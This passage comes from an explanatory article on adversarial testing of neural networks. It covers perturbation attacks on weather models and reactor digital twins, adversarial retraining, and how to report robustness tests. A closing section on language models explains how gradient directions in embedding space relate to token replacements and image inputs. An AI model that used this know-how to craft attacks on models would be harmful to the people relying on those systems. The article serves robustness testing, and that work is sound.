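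These ratios make the perturbations look smaller than they are. The noise was spread over all 20 weather variables, while the designed perturbations altered only one, so the global perturbation was typically about 2.5 times as large as the noise at each point it altered. The patch perturbation covered 60,000 of about a million grid points and was about twice as large as the noise there. The evidence that the noise was harmless also comes from the average of an ensemble of noisy forecasts, in which opposite effects partly cancel. A fairer test would add noise of the same total length to the same variable and region and compare single forecasts.

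Imgrund and colleagues worked with much smaller perturbations, limiting the added noise to 0.25% of the typical error of a short forecast. For 100 cities and dates in 2022, they tried to make GenCast forecast extreme weather two days ahead. This took noise of about 0.08% on average for extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% for extreme rain. At the 0.25% limit, the forecast temperature rose by 24.6°C on average and the wind by 30.7 m/s. The perturbations could also hide real events, and in one case GenCast no longer forecast that Hurricane Katrina would reach New Orleans.

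GenCast is one of the networks in which Selz and Craig found almost no growth of tiny perturbations. The two results are compatible because a network can damp nearly all small errors and still be extremely sensitive to a few, and Selz and Craig didn't choose their perturbations to exploit that sensitivity.

The researchers found that a statistical check caught fewer than 3.1% of the altered data cases, even under ideal conditions. They concluded that weather services should delay large-scale use of such models unless those services can fully trust their data sources, since no certifiably robust weather models existed. However, the researchers put the perturbations directly into the finished weather map, while a real attacker would have to alter raw observations. A weather centre combines those observations with other data and a previous forecast, which might remove some of the perturbation.

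Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) are less alarmed in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a report by the technology company Eviden for ECMWF. They state that nobody has observed such attacks on operational systems and that the attacks would take considerable expertise and effort. They recommend monitoring the input data and having an independent team search for weaknesses, partly because no standard benchmarks exist.

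They also explain why adversarial training suits weather models poorly. An image classifier should ignore small changes to a photograph, but small changes in today's weather should often lead to a very different forecast. Training a model to ignore them could make it less accurate. The authors advise using such perturbations in training only where the model reacts strongly and the atmosphere wouldn't. A tester needs a physical reference to identify those cases.

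Their comparison with physics-based models is less convincing. They consider computing damaging perturbations for those models infeasible because of the cost and time. But ECMWF has used an adjoint model to compute fast-growing perturbations for its ensemble since 1992. Access is probably the more important difference, because anyone can download the leading neural weather models and run them on a single graphics processor.

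### Reactor models: concentration and magnitude

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) tested four networks that imitate a simulation of a heat exchanger of the kind used in nuclear plants. Each network takes 102 inputs, which are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. It returns the pressure and velocity at 3,977 points. All four had similar errors on ordinary test data, from 1.3 to 1.5%, so their accuracy did not indicate which would be most vulnerable.

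The researchers then let a search that needs no gradients change a few inputs within their normal operating ranges. To explain the results, they computed the sensitivity $s_i$ of each input, which is the gain of a perturbation of that input alone, and combined these into an effective dimension:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This number is 1 if the network is sensitive to only one input and 102 if it is equally sensitive to all of them. For the toy network it is $20^2/182$, or 2.2. The formula resembles the one for ensemble dimension, but it counts inputs instead of directions. A network that responds only to the average of 100 inputs has one sensitive direction and an effective dimension of 100. The number is therefore useful for studying attacks that can alter only a few sensors.

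The effective dimension describes how concentrated the sensitivity is. The damage also depends on how large the sensitivity is, and a natural measure of this is the combined sensitivity $\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$. We can estimate it from the averages Roy and colleagues report by multiplying the mean sensitivity by 102 and dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. The last three columns show how often the search changed the prediction by at least 30%.

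| Network | Effective dimension | Mean sensitivity | Combined sensitivity | 1 input changed | Up to 3 inputs | Up to 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 | 17% | 95% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 | 9% | 23% | 62% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 | 9% | 13% | 36% |

POD-DeepONet was the easiest to disturb through a single input, because nearly all of its sensitivity is to one input. Changing more inputs added almost nothing. S-DeepONet has a larger combined sensitivity, spread over four or five inputs, so an attacker who can change three of them gets most of the effect. The other two networks are at least as sensitive overall, but an attacker has to change many inputs to exploit that sensitivity.

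The researchers attribute POD-DeepONet's resistance to its low mean sensitivity and to an output layer that can produce only 32 basic patterns. The mean is misleading because it averages one sensitive input with about a hundred that have almost no effect. POD-DeepONet's combined sensitivity is only about a quarter below that of the others. Concentration and magnitude don't fully explain the results either, since NOMAD and MIMONet have almost the same values for both, but with ten inputs the search succeeded far more often on NOMAD. The diagnostic is promising but still needs a test on new networks, because it is based on four networks and an explanation that came after the results.

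Random changes to the same number of inputs rarely succeeded. For S-DeepONet with three inputs, their success rate was 1.0%, compared with 95% for the search. The random baseline had only 50 tries per case, probably far fewer than the search, which took about two minutes per attack. Giving both the same number of tries would make the comparison more informative but is unlikely to close such a large gap.

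Perturbations that worked on S-DeepONet disturbed the other networks in only 2 to 6% of cases. By contrast, in Khrulkov and Oseledets's tests on image classifiers, a single perturbation caused several networks to misclassify images. A tester therefore can't assume that a result for one network applies to another trained for the same task.

### When a large response is correct

If the fluid enters a heat exchanger faster, the pressure and velocity inside should change. Roy and colleagues describe their largest error, 62.8%, as a difference between the perturbed and unperturbed predictions, so part of it may be the correct response. To measure the error properly, the tester has to rerun the simulation with the perturbed input.

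*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026) searches for perturbations that affect the error of a neural operator, a network that imitates a numerical solver for differential equations. If $F$ is the network and $G$ the solver, the error at an input $x$ is $e(x)=F(x)-G(x)$. A perfect network would respond to perturbations exactly as the solver does, so it would have no error even at a very sensitive input. The relevant Jacobian is therefore that of the error, $J_e=J_F-J_G$.

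A small perturbation changes the error $e$ most when it points along the leading singular vector of $J_e$. This change may hardly affect the error's size, because it can point in any direction relative to $e$. The error's size grows fastest along $J_e^Te$, the gradient of half the squared error, $\frac12\|e\|^2$.

For example, suppose $J_e$ is diag(10, 9, 1) and the network's current error is (0, 1, 0). The gradient is (0, 9, 0), which points along the second axis. A perturbation of size 0.01 along that axis raises the squared error from 1 to 1.19. The same perturbation along the first axis, where the gain is largest, raises it only to 1.01, because the new error is perpendicular to the old one. The first axis raises the error more than the second only for perturbations larger than about 0.95, when the error has grown more than ninefold.

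Sun compared searches for the largest change in the network's output with searches for the largest error against a solver rerun on the perturbed input. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of one-dimensional fluid flow, the output search reached a final error of 0.10 at the largest perturbation size, and the error search reached 0.73. Measuring error against the solver's original answer worked no better than ignoring the solver. At small perturbation sizes the differences were modest, with errors of 0.10 and 0.13.

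Sun then retrained the networks on the perturbations that the searches found, together with the solver's new answers. The table compares this with retraining on random perturbations, for the Burgers equation and for Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through a porous material. "Damage" is the increase in half the squared error under a new attack.

| Training | Burgers: damage | Darcy: damage (millionths) | Darcy: leading singular value of $J_e$ |
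|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0092 | 9.7 | 0.0013 |
| Retrained on designed perturbations, new solver answers | 0.0031 | 1.7 | 0.0024 |
| Retrained on random perturbations, new solver answers | 0.0080 | 4.8 | 0.0019 |
| Retrained on random perturbations, old answers | 0.0428 | 3.7 | 0.0017 |

For Darcy flow, retraining on designed perturbations cut the damage by more than 80%, even though the leading singular value nearly doubled. A tester who looked only at that value would have concluded the network had become less robust. For Burgers, training on random perturbations with the original answers made the damage almost five times as large, presumably because it taught the network to ignore changes that matter.

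On the original Darcy data, however, the network retrained on designed perturbations was not the most accurate. In a separate comparison for Burgers' equation, training on random perturbations with solutions recomputed by the solver gave the lowest worst-case error on inputs like the training data, while designed perturbations did best on unfamiliar inputs. The method also needs a solver that can compute gradients, and backpropagating through many solver steps takes so much memory and time that Sun could run only six rounds of retraining for the Navier–Stokes equations.

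### A test report that a reader can judge

A statement such as "the network withstood our attack" leaves out most of what a reader needs. The table below gives a fuller report for the two-layer toy network. After the test, an engineer changes the first layer from diag(10, 3, 1) to diag(2, 3, 1), which reduces the largest gain found.

| Item | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Output | All three outputs | Same |
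| Norm | Euclidean, for input and output | Same |
| Amplitude | 0.01, with the same gain at 0.005 | Same |
| Method and number of runs | Power iteration, 20 random starts, 40 rounds each | Same, from fresh starts |
| Ensemble dimension | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain along the direction found before the fix | 10 | 2 |
| Gains of the first three directions, each perpendicular to the earlier ones | 10, 9, 1 | 9, 2, 1 |
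| 1,600 random perturbations: root-mean-square and largest gain | 7.8 and 10.0 | 5.4 and 9.0 |
| Certified upper bound | 30 | 9 |

The ensemble dimension of 1.00 means that the 20 runs all found the same direction, so their agreement adds little information. The list of gains shows that a second direction is almost as sensitive. Without the new search, the fix would seem to have reduced the largest gain by 80% instead of 10%.

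The random baseline uses as much computation as the search, counting each round of power iteration as two forward runs. It does just as well here because the network has only three inputs. If it did as well on a network with 150,000 inputs, the likely explanation would be that the network has many equally sensitive directions or that the search has failed.

After the fix, each of the two layers has a largest gain of 3, so the upper bound is their product, 9. The search also found a gain of 9, so that is exactly the largest gain. Before the fix, the search gave a lower bound of 10, and the upper bound was 30. The two bounds rarely meet for large networks, and when they don't, the report should state that no useful upper bound is available.

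For a real network, the report should also give the number of inputs tested, how the tester chose them and how many failed, because sensitivity varies from input to input. It should state how large a change counts as a failure, and the tester should set that size before seeing the results. If the network imitates a physical system, the report should also state whether the tester recomputed the reference answer for the perturbed input.

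### Language models

A photograph's pixel values can change by small amounts, but each text token has a fixed embedding, so a user who can only type text can choose only among those embeddings. Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 of them in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A search in that space will almost always return a point that isn't any token's embedding.

Replacing a token can change the output much less than a free perturbation of the same length. Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions and the gradient of the output is (10, 1). The current token has two possible replacements, which would change its embedding by (0.1, 2) or (−0.3, 1). In the linear approximation, these replacements change the output by 3 and −2. A free perturbation as long as the first replacement could change it by about 20, but no text produces that perturbation.

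A tester also can't safely assume that the token nearest to a sensitive direction has the same effect. Replacing a token is usually a large step, so the response may no longer be linear, and the real change can be smaller or larger than the gradient predicts. The tester can use the gradient to choose which replacements to try, but has to run the model on the actual text. Islam and colleagues' rounding jumps are even further from anything a user could type, because they came from embedding changes far smaller than the distance between two tokens.

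Sensitive directions in the embedding space still matter where users can supply continuous inputs, such as images, which many models convert into embeddings. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can also alter the embeddings directly. For ordinary text, a test report should replace the norm and amplitude with the edits the tester allowed, such as the number of tokens changed, and should identify who or what checked that the meaning stayed the same. It should also include the altered text so that readers can judge whether anyone might plausibly write it.
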